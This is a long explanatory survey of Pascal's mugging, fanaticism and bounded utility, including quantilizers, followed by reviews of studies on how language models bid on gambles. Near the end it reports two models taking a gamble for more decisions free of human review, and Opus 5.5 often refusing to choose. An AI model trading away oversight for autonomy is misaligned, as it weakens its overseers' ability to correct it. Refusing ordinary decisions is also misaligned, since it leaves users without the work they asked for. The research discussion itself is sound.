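The two theories nearly agree about the ordinary gamble, but for the long shot there is a wide range of probabilities where expected value theory requires you to gamble and Tarsney's theory permits either choice. The mugger also gains nothing by promising more lives. If you replace the 2,000 lives with 3↑↑↑↑3, the last figure in the table stays at about 0.30%, because a prize can at most lift the total above any level you name, and 2,000 lives nearly always do that already.

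Dominance can also rank options when expected utility can't. If you take one dollar off every prize in the St Petersburg game, the expected value of the reduced game is still infinite, but the original game dominates it.

The probability below which you may ignore a long shot depends on how uncertain you are. Tarsney considers a choice between saving one life for sure and a tiny chance of an astronomical number of future lives. You may choose either option if that chance is below roughly 1 divided by the width of your uncertainty, measured in lives. He puts that width at a billion at least, so the threshold is around one in a billion or lower. At a probability of 10⁻³⁰, he thinks it plausible that you may save the one life.

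This may not be enough to justify keeping the five dollars. If the money could save a thousandth of a life, the limit for the mugging is about 1,000 times lower, at one in 10¹². A mugger as credible as Bostrom's, at one in 10¹⁶, falls well below that. But if the width of your uncertainty is more than about 10¹³ lives, and the promise is large enough, dominance requires you to pay. The observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies, so an agent that isn't sure how many of them are inhabited could easily be that uncertain. Tarsney accepts such results. He says that if dominance requires a gamble that looks absurd, we have discovered a much better argument for taking it.

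Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that no option is better than another unless it dominates, and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. The designer of an AI must also decide what it should do when its theory permits both options. If it settles such cases by expected utility, it pays the mugger, and if it settles them by ignoring small probabilities, it has the problems of a threshold again. In a later paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney still recommends an intermediate position, in which an agent's preferences about such gambles can be incomplete.

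### The best one percent of ordinary actions

All these rules identify the best option, or at least the acceptable ones, so a mistake in the rule can lead an agent to a terrible choice. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called the quantilizer, an AI that doesn't look for the best option.

A quantilizer starts from an ordinary distribution of actions, such as what a human assistant might do in the same situation and how often. It ranks these actions by expected utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by how common each ordinarily is. If q is 1%, it picks from the top 1% of what the assistant would ordinarily do, as ranked by expected utility.

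Suppose an action has an ordinary probability of g. If it is in the top group, the AI scales its probability up to g/q, because the group's ordinary probabilities add up to only q and the new ones must add up to 1. If it isn't in the top group, its new probability is zero. An action on the borderline is only partly in the group, so its new probability is between zero and g/q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is.

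This also limits the expected harm, which is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does. No action's probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm can't have either. If an ordinary assistant would do $10 of harm a day on average, a quantilizer with a q of 1% would do at most $1,000 a day on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know in advance which actions are harmful.

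Now the mugger demands five dollars. Suppose one person in 100,000 would pay. By the AI's calculation, paying is the best action by an unimaginable margin, so it goes straight to the top of the list. With a q of 1%, the AI pays with probability

(1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,000

A maximizer would pay the mugger every time, but the quantilizer refuses 999 times out of 1,000. The mugger can't raise the chance of being paid by promising more, because paying already ranks first by expected utility.

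The designer has to choose q, and a smaller q gives better results at a higher risk. At a q of 1, the AI only imitates people. At a q of 1 in 100,000, it always pays the mugger. The guarantee also weakens over a series of separate choices. If the AI makes ten choices with a q of 1%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it ordinarily is. To avoid this, the AI would have to sample a whole plan at once, and the ordinary distribution of long plans may be hard to describe.

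The quantilizer also does not protect against demands that people often comply with. If half of all people would press a key when a stranger asked them to, an AI with a q of 1% that ranks pressing the key first will press it every time.

The ranking is still a problem. With a Solomonoff prior and unbounded utility, the AI either can't rank its actions, because the expected-utility sums don't converge, or ranks them by their effects on people in the least likely scenarios. The top 1% would then be an arbitrary selection of things people ordinarily do. Such an AI would seldom give its money away, but it wouldn't be much use as an assistant unless the designer also bounded its utility, changed its prior or found another way to make its expected utilities finite.

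## Could it be rational to pay?

Every rule that protects an agent from the mugger also leads it into a bad choice somewhere else. Some philosophers therefore defend fanaticism, the view that any nonzero chance of a payoff is better than a given sure good if the payoff is large enough. A fanatic can still refuse a particular mugger, for instance by believing him less as his promises grow. But if the probability that the mugger keeps his promise stays at one in 10¹⁶, as it does for Bostrom's Pascal, then some finite promise is large enough to justify handing over the wallet, and a larger one justifies handing over everything Pascal owns.

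### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells a story about a bargain with the devil. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years as the one before, and its chance of working is 0.999 times as high.

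| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 20,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in a billion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

You make all 50,000 swaps with the devil within an hour, and you die that night. After about 36,800 swaps, your ticket was already as unlikely to work as Bostrom's mugger was to keep his promise.

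Each swap looks like an improvement, yet hardly anyone would trade the first ticket for the last. You could decide that the last ticket is better, which is called fanaticism, or recklessness in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. You could refuse one of the swaps, which is called timidity and means that at some point you turn down a slightly less probable payoff however much larger it is. Or you could accept every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but then you have to give up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

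An agent must be timid, accept extreme long shots, or reject transitivity. If it isn't timid, it will always prefer some ticket with a slightly lower chance of working to the one it has. A finite number of these steps leads from certainty down to any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first. The proof doesn't depend on maximizing expected utility, so it also applies to decision rules that nobody has thought of yet.

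Larry Temkin has argued at length for giving up transitivity, but Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option. They aren't inclined to take it, but they think it would be fair to consider it more seriously given the problems with the alternatives. Intransitive preferences would be an obvious weakness in an AI. An agent that prefers each new ticket to the last, and the first to the 50,000th, would pay the devil to get the first ticket back and then start swapping again.

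Yudkowsky had already described a similar sequence, based on an argument by Wei Dai. *Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky and steven0461, 2012) summarizes it as a choice between probably living for 10^(10¹⁰) years and accepting near-certain death for a tiny chance, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, of living unimaginably longer. The first option seems better no matter how long the second lifespan is, but a series of small steps that each look attractive leads from the first to the second. If each step lowers the chance by 0.1%, it takes about 2.3 million steps. An agent that refuses the final gamble must either have a bounded utility function or not be maximizing expected utility.

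An ordinary dislike of risk isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent can give a good outcome less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. A chance of one in 10¹⁶ then counts as one in 10³², but the mugger can offset this by multiplying the payoff he promises by another 10¹⁶.

### The price of stopping

Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid agent has to protect even payoffs it probably won't get, though refusing a swap might seem reasonable when the ticket it already holds is worth an enormous amount.

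Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if a certain raffle ticket wins, which has a 10% chance of happening. A timid agent might judge that no number of lives at 9.9% is better than this. Now somebody modifies the machine to save 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. That is surely an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After a thousand changes the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or nobody if the fault occurs. Each change almost certainly multiplied the number of lives by ten if the ticket wins, and at worst it cost one life. But the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, so the agent has to insist that the final machine is no better than the original. (An agent with a higher ceiling would need larger numbers, but the argument is the same.)

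Timidity can also make a choice depend on places the agent can't affect. Take an AI that values n lives at 1 − e^(−n/10¹⁰). A coin toss has settled whether a trillion people live in a distant galaxy. They exist if it landed heads, and otherwise the universe is empty. The AI doesn't know the result, and it has two plans to choose from:

- **Plan A** creates 3↑↑↑↑3 lives if the coin landed heads.
- **Plan B** creates a trillion lives if the coin landed tails and a further long shot succeeds. The probability of both together is one in a trillion.

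The AI chooses plan B. If the coin landed heads, the trillion people in the other galaxy already bring its utility so close to the ceiling that even 3↑↑↑↑3 more would add almost nothing. If the other galaxy were empty regardless of the coin flip, the AI would choose plan A, which offers far more lives than plan B at 500 billion times the probability.

An agent with bounded utility is also absurdly cautious near its upper limit. Suppose you could have 10¹⁰ years of happy life if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in return for one more second of misery if the coin lands tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to your upper limit, you should refuse. An agent that ignores small probabilities would accept, but it has the same problem near its probability threshold.

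A ceiling on total value doesn't stop unlikely possibilities from determining the best choice, either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of horror. The government can choose a policy that improves everyone's life a little if the histories are true, or one that helps just a few people if they are false. With a ceiling, the second policy may be better, because if the histories are true, the world is already so good that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

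A designer worried about threats of torture also needs a floor on utility. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even less plausible, because each extra year of misery seems no less bad than the one before. If 10¹⁰ years of misery took an agent close to its floor, it would rather face a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ years than a 51% chance of 10¹⁰.

### A game better than all its prizes

Fanaticism conflicts with rules that are even harder to give up than the devil's swaps. To show this, Beckstead and Thomas build a version of the St Petersburg game using fanaticism alone. Fanaticism implies that for any starting prize, there is a first prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the starting prize for certain. There is then a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for certain, and so on, with the chance halving each time. The game pays the first prize with probability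 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on.

Playing the game is at least as good as having only the 1/4 chance of the second prize, because you also have a chance at all the others. Playing is therefore better than getting the first prize for certain. By the same reasoning, it is better than getting the second prize for certain, or the third, or any other prize in the game.

This is a problem because of two principles that both look obvious:

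- If option A turns out at least as well as option B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B.
- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

We used the first principle to show that the game is better than each of its own outcomes. The second principle then implies that the game is better than itself, which is impossible. So a fanatic has to reject one of the two principles, even if they don't use expected utility. Lin violated the second when she paid for a taxi to swap her St Petersburg ticket and then wouldn't swap it. An agent with a ceiling on its utility can keep both principles, since it can't construct the game.

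The problem is worse with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of some finite number of happy years is better than a century for certain, the same chance of living forever must be better too. A fanatic therefore prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, as in Pascal's wager.

Fanaticism might matter less in practice than it seems to. Our descendants would probably need a stable, flourishing civilization to have any hope of finding an infinite payoff, so a fanatic has a reason to want one too. But the reason is strange. For a fanatic, the main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living long enough for somebody to discover how to give you infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly matter.

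The two aims sometimes conflict. Beckstead and Thomas describe people in the far future who have reached the limits of technology. They are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and they are right. They could build a utopia, but as fanatics they would spend almost everything on further research into infinite payoffs. Each failure would make them more certain that the research was hopeless, but never certain enough to stop.

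Being unsure about fanaticism doesn't help an AI, because giving even a little weight to an unbounded theory of value makes its own utility unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows from few assumptions. Suppose that the AI and each theory it takes seriously rank options by expected utility, and that the AI never goes against a ranking that all the theories share. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, and one unbounded term makes the whole sum unbounded. The AI could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most probable, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman call "My Favourite Theory", but it would then ignore a rival theory that it finds almost as likely.

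### Malaria nets and positronium

Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek all accepted fanatical choices, mostly because expected value theory requires them. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, looks for reasons to accept them that don't depend on that theory. He asks where you should give $2,000. One charity will certainly save a life by distributing malaria nets. The other studies computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. Your money may have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making this research succeed, and the computers would then run infinitely many blissful minds.

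Wilkinson's own intuition is to save the life, but he doesn't trust it because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

These mistakes are a good reason to be wary of intuition here, but not much of a reason to believe fanaticism. Somebody who ignores a 1% risk will soon run into trouble, while ignoring a risk of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ will almost certainly never hurt them. Monton makes a similar point, and Wilkinson replies that the world's fate depends on the choices of countless agents, so even very unlikely outcomes will eventually happen to someone. But at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that would require vastly more agents than our universe is known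 to contain.

Wilkinson also uses a sequence like the devil's, but he concedes that an opponent might reject one of the steps. His next argument is harder to reject. It seems that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. If you would rather save one life for certain than gamble on saving two, you should also prefer saving a million for certain to taking the same gamble on saving two million.

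Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that, for some small probability, no payoff is better than a certain good of some size. If a gamble at that probability can still be better than a much smaller certain good, scaling up the payoffs reverses the choice. The AI in the last example prefers a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion lives to 1,000 lives for certain. If you multiply both payoffs by 1,000, it prefers a million lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of a quadrillion.

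The other possibility is that the gamble is never better than a certain good, however small that good is. Then there must be two probabilities between the small one and certainty, as close together as you like, where no payoff at the lower probability is better than any payoff at the higher one. An AI with a ceiling has the first problem, and an AI that ignores small probabilities has the second.

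The first problem seems easier to accept. Wilkinson assumes that every additional life adds the same value, and he argues that a unit of moral value can't be worth less just because there are already many. But the defender of a ceiling either denies that lives keep adding the same value or thinks that the right attitude to risk depends on how much is at stake, and both positions are coherent.

### Egypt and the Indus Valley

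The Egyptology objection is that the population of ancient Egypt shouldn't affect our choices today. A utility function with both an upper and a lower bound is always open to this objection. The exponential utility function avoids it only because it has no lower bound, so utility can fall without limit if the world's total value can fall below zero.

Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a version of it anyway, because they may not know what happened in Egypt. He uses Tarsney's result that enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option. Let v be the value of the safe option, ε the chance that the risky one succeeds, and B the unknown value of the past. For any total u below the size of the prize, compare how likely each option is to reach it. The risky option wins if

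probability that B is between u − v and u < ε × probability that B is below u

The left side is the chance that the past falls short of u by so little that adding v closes the gap. If B is spread widely enough, with enough probability on extremely bad pasts, this chance is always small enough. For a choice between 1,000 certain lives and a one-in-a-million chance of a vast number, a suitable distribution with a spread of a billion lives is enough. The risky option then dominates, although it wouldn't be better if you knew exactly what had happened.

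We know too much about Egypt to be that uncertain, so Wilkinson moves the example to the less well understood Indus Valley civilization, which flourished between 3300 and 1300 BCE. In this version, years of digging could tell you exactly how good or bad life there was. You know that whatever you found, you would judge the risky option no better than the safe one, but until you dig, you have to judge it better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism and calls the problem the Indology objection.

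It is certainly odd, but Bronze Age history is a poor source of this much uncertainty. No plausible discovery in the Indus Valley would add or subtract trillions of lives, and smaller values of ε require an even wider spread. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the whole universe could be wide enough, but archaeology could not resolve that uncertainty.

### Russell's extra coin

Jeffrey Sanford Russell thinks both arguments from remote places and times prove too much. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021), he starts with separability, the principle that seems to lie behind the distant-galaxy case. Under separability, which of two options is better never depends on what is happening elsewhere. He then describes three games that create happy lives. One of them, W, is a St Petersburg game, and the other two use an extra coin.

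| Extra coin | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coin first lands heads on | toss 1 | toss 2 | toss 3 | toss 1 | toss 2 | toss 3 |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X creates one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8 and so on. W always creates one more life than X at the same odds, so W is better than X. Y has the same odds as X, so W is better than Y too.

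Now suppose X decides how many people live in our galaxy and Y decides how many live in a distant one. By separability, replacing X with W in our galaxy is an improvement, and so is replacing Y with W in the distant one. But if both galaxies get the same result of W, these two improvements leave the total number of people unchanged, however the coins land.

So if only the number of lives matters, we have to give up either separability or stochastic dominance. Russell notes that you could limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism, but it is hard to see why distant galaxies should be irrelevant only in those cases. You could also deny that only the number of lives matters. Perhaps, past some point, extra lives in one galaxy can't make up for losses in another. The natural way to develop this view limits the value of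 each galaxy, and then fanaticism is false.

The Indology argument, which Wilkinson used to defend fanaticism, has a more direct problem because it relies on a principle that a fanatic can't accept. The principle is that if one option is no better than another whatever you might learn, it is no better now. Suppose there are two independent games, each better than any of its own prizes, and the second pays slightly more than the first. The second game is better. But once you learn what it paid, you would rather have a ticket for the first, whatever the result, so the principle implies that the second game is no better.

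The same principle causes trouble even when very little is at stake. Suppose a mountain hike and a one-person show are such different pleasures that neither is better, and adding a free sticker to the hike still doesn't make it better than the show. One plan gives you the hike and the sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first plan is better, since it offers the same chances of a hike and a show, plus a chance of a sticker. But whichever way the coin lands, the first plan's outcome is not better than the second's.

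Russell doesn't say whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange. Wilkinson (2023) replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that an Egyptology argument remains compelling and that its premises can be defended against Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) continued the debate in *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's original defense. Kosonen's money pump (2025) is another argument against maximizing unbounded expected utility.

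### The captain and the two islands

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a narrower claim that covers only rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only boat. One person is on the small island, which you are certain to reach. Four people are on the large island, which you can reach only if the sea is calm, and the chance of that is one in three.

Suppose you don't know who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you head there, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If you head for the large island, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15, so all five would want you to try for the large island. Learning who is where shouldn't change the decision, because it doesn't matter which people you save.

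There are n people on the small island and m on the large one, which you have a chance p of reaching. Someone who doesn't know which island they are on has an n/(n + m) chance of being saved if you go to the small island, and a pm/(n + m) chance if you try for the large one. Trying for the large island is better whenever pm is greater than n. If p is one in 10¹⁶ and one person is on the small island, you should leave that person to die once the large island has more than 10¹⁶ people.

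This is the best argument for fanaticism because it depends only on each person wanting the higher of two chances of staying alive, not on anyone liking long shots. Even someone who ignores small probabilities in their own life could agree, provided they use small probabilities to break ties. Anyone who rejects the argument has to accept that a plan can be worse even though it gives everybody a better chance, and an AI with a ceiling has to accept the same about some rescues.

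Infinity also undermines this argument. Kowalczyk imagines an endless row of people in danger and two ways to help. The first gives you a 1/3 chance of saving just the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The second gives you the same chances of saving the same numbers of people, but it skips the first person, and each possible outcome saves a different group, with no overlap. The first method is certain to save the first person and gives everyone else twice the chance that the second does, so it should be better. But both methods have the same probabilities of saving the same numbers of people, so they should be equally good.

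Kowalczyk responds that "better" may have no definite meaning in infinite cases. Galileo found a similar problem when he compared the square numbers with the whole numbers. There are fewer squares, because most whole numbers aren't squares, but you can pair each whole number with its own square and leave none over. "Fewer" has a clear meaning for finite collections, but we can extend it to infinite ones in more than one way. If "better" is similar, the island argument is safe as long as the number of possible people is finite.

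Kowalczyk also explains why a fanatic might hesitate over a real offer. Suppose an expert tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. That is 1.25 expected lives, which is better than saving one for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be wrong by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You should then be quite unsure that the gamble is better, even if fanaticism is true. This hesitation is sensible when 100 quadrillion lives are at stake, but the mugger can promise to save so many that no such error would matter.

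### How far would an AI go with the devil?

An AI's designer can't avoid the trilemma by adding more rules, but can choose where the AI goes wrong. Suppose the devil's tickets are for lives instead of years, and the universe is otherwise empty. Each new ticket offers ten times as many lives as the last, at 0.999 times the probability.

| How the AI chooses | When it stops | What it has then |
|---|---|---|
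| Counts every life equally | never | less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance after 50,000 swaps |
| Does the same, but ignores chances below one in a million | after about 13,800 swaps | about a one in a million chance of 10¹³⁸⁰⁰ lives |
| Values n lives at 1 − e^(−n/10⁸⁰) | after 81 swaps | a 92% chance of 10⁸¹ lives |
| Values n lives at 1 − e^(−n/10¹⁰) | after 11 swaps | a 98.9% chance of 10¹¹ lives |

A threshold stops the AI eventually, but by then it has gambled away almost all chance of saving anyone. Even a very high ceiling works much better, because each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and the payoff soon reaches the ceiling. But a ceiling of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would take far too many swaps to reach.

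This favors a bounded utility function for an AI, whatever the right theory is for people. A machine with a Solomonoff prior can't use fanaticism as a rule, because its expected utilities have no finite value if its utility is unbounded. Restricting fanaticism to finite cases, as Kowalczyk does, doesn't help much, because every choice that machine makes involves infinitely many possibilities. An AI with bounded utility will still choose badly in cases like the one with the distant galaxy. But nobody can make a trillion people exist in another galaxy to exploit that weakness, while anyone who can talk to an AI can offer it the devil's tickets.

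## How do current AI models treat small chances of large payoffs?

Developers train language models on text and feedback instead of giving them a utility function, so the way to find out how a model treats small chances of large payoffs is to offer it such gambles and see what it chooses.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Pascal's mugging on a language model. The forum post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) covers other puzzles about choice and probability, including Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. Researchers have also run many experiments with ordinary bets, but the closest they have come to testing a mugging is the St Petersburg game.

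### Ten dollars for an infinite game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. They put each question to each model 30 times with some randomness in its answers and 10 times with the randomness set to zero, then took the median bid. In the runs with randomness, 26 of the 28 models named a finite sum, typically about $10. People also tend to bid low, so the models looked sensibly cautious.

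Huang and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways, including a version that stops after 20 tosses and pays 2²⁰ dollars, a little over $1 million, if heads never comes up. Each toss adds $1 to the expected winnings and the chance of no heads adds another, so the game is worth $21. With randomness, 26 of the 28 models fell into a category that covered bids of exactly $21 and any infinite bids.

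Many models offered about twice as much for the shortened game as for the full one, which is strange because the shortened game never pays more and sometimes pays less. Perhaps they bid the expected value when it is an ordinary number, and otherwise name a price that sounds reasonable.

A player who bids $21 also gives full weight to a 1 in 524,288 chance of winning a million dollars. An agent that ignored chances below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 would bid about $17. So at these odds, most of the models showed no sign of discounting small probabilities.

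In two other versions, the prompt gave the model a budget. In the first, the model had $10,000 to play 100 games at the same price, so it could bid at most $100 a game. About half of the models bid the full $100, which gives a player less than a 2% chance of coming out ahead. In the second, the model had either $100 or $10,000 for a single game, and 13 of the 28 models fell into a group whose bids reached roughly everything they had, or infinity. Anyone who pays $10,000 for one game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting the money back.

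Yudkowsky feared that an expected-utility maximizer would give up a whole fortune for a tiny chance of a huge payoff. But when the prompt didn't mention a budget, nearly all of the models had named a finite price for the same game. Even when Huang and colleagues made the models first work out the game's expected value, which is infinite, 23 of the 28 gave a finite bid.

Further training changed the models' bids more than their response patterns. The researchers compared three pairs of Qwen models, each with an earlier version and one trained further to follow instructions. With the randomness off, this training lowered the bid in 25 of 48 comparisons. But only 10 of 42 response patterns became more like those of people, who would bid less for the shortened game and somewhat more if they were richer. Telling all 28 models to imagine being human also left most of the patterns unchanged.

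### Training in mathematics

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always picks the higher expected payoff. The study used three pairs of options, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for certain. It presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with either stated odds or a list of past results.

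The leading models split into two groups, neither of which behaved much like people. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, made choices that correlated with the imaginary agent's at 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and only 0.14 for people, though Ge and colleagues had deliberately chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

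Training for mathematics may explain the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs with the conversational models, but a version that its developers trained for mathematics belongs with the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues found the same split in other model families. Developers who only want a model to be better at mathematics may therefore also be making it more like the agent in Pascal's mugging.

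In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend over time. They gave OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount, and looked for the guaranteed amount at which each model stopped gambling. On their scale, a model that follows expected value switches at about 9.5 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The older models also came closer to 9.5 when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, which fits the idea that models calculate expected value when the format makes it easy.

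*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports another set of gambles, on which two models differed sharply. GPT-5 nano took 99.9% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the safe option and 0.2% of those that had a lower one. The older GPT-4o mini took 83% and 54%, respectively.

### Ten million dollars

The leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how far below the expected value a sure payment could fall before the model preferred the gamble.

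| Model | Gamble worth $10 | Gamble worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout.

Most of these figures are too small to show that a model's utility has an upper limit, even though caution grows with the stakes. An agent whose utility was the logarithm of its winnings would accept about 13% less than the expected value at every scale, which is close to what Opus 5 and Gemini did at $10 million. A logarithm has no upper limit, so a mugger could still exploit that agent with a large enough promise. Sonnet 5's 24% is closer to the 25% less that an agent would accept if it valued winnings of x at −1/x. That agent's utility does have an upper limit, because it never rises above zero. But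 measurements up to $10 million can't show what a model would do when offered a googol.

Opus 5 also gave reasons for turning down a gamble with a higher expected value. In one scenario, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It calculated that the gamble had an expected value of about 45 but chose 14, explaining that its own independence wasn't something to maximize and that human oversight would catch its mistakes. When the safe option was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared it with the gamble's expected value of 45 and took the gamble.

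Yudkowsky had worried about a machine with no way to reject an absurd total, but here Opus 5 worked out the total and rejected it. A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, though. When Mikaelson and colleagues tested four leading models for stability by repeating a question or changing an irrelevant detail, Opus 5's switching point varied the most. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. Refusing would protect a model from the mugger but make it useless for ordinary decisions that involve risk.

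### The safer bet and the higher price

Models can also rank the same two gambles differently depending on how the question is asked. In 25,920 separate calls, an experimenter gave 28 pairs of gambles to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each pair had one gamble with a good chance of a modest payoff and another with a smaller chance of a larger payoff. In some calls the experimenter asked which gamble the model preferred, and in others the lowest price at which it would sell one of them.

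The models' choices between gambles disagreed with the prices they put on them 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% of the time at the highest. Most often, a model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles well enough.

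This inconsistency could cost a model money. Suppose it chooses the safer gamble over the riskier one but prices the safer one at $8 and the riskier one at $10. If it would both buy and sell at those prices, you could sell it the riskier gamble for $10, let it swap that for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $8, for a $2 profit. A mugger might also have more success asking the model what his promise is worth than asking whether it accepts the promise.

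Other experiments make it look even less likely that models follow a single stable rule. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the numerical scale of the payoffs changed how often they cooperated, with some models cooperating more and others less. The scale shouldn't matter to an agent that values each point equally.

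In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), four models could bet on a game that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. The average loss was ten cents per dollar bet, so an expected-value maximizer would never play. The models went bankrupt in 11.5% of runs with the plainest prompt and in 59% of runs when the prompt included five extra pieces of text, two of which stated the payout and the odds. The increase seems to have come from the extra text as a whole rather than from the payout and odds alone, because among prompts of equal length, those that stated both led to fewer bankruptcies.

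A model's cautious answer to one question about risk is weak evidence of how it will answer another. A model that bids only $10 to play the St Petersburg game might refuse to pay Pascal's mugger, or it might pay him if he phrases the offer as a calculation.

### Teaching a model to follow its own numbers

Models can look much more like expected-utility maximizers when they decide whether to attempt a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost them $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions roughly maximized expected utility given their own estimates of their chances of success. But those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many jobs.

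Overestimating a probability matters little when a dollar is at stake, but in Pascal's mugging it can reverse the decision. If the stranger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰, as the Solomonoff prior would give it, an offer of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives is worth only 10⁻³⁰ lives in expectation. If a model instead puts the probability at one in a billion, the expected value rises to 10⁹¹ lives, and an agent that maximizes expected value would accept.

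Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to make six small open models choose more consistently. In one case, a model reads about a student and estimates the probability that the student will drop out. It then has to decide whether to provide academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. In general, if acting needlessly costs a and failing to act costs b, the model should act when its probability is at least

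a / (a + b)

For the student, this is 100/1,100, or about 9%.

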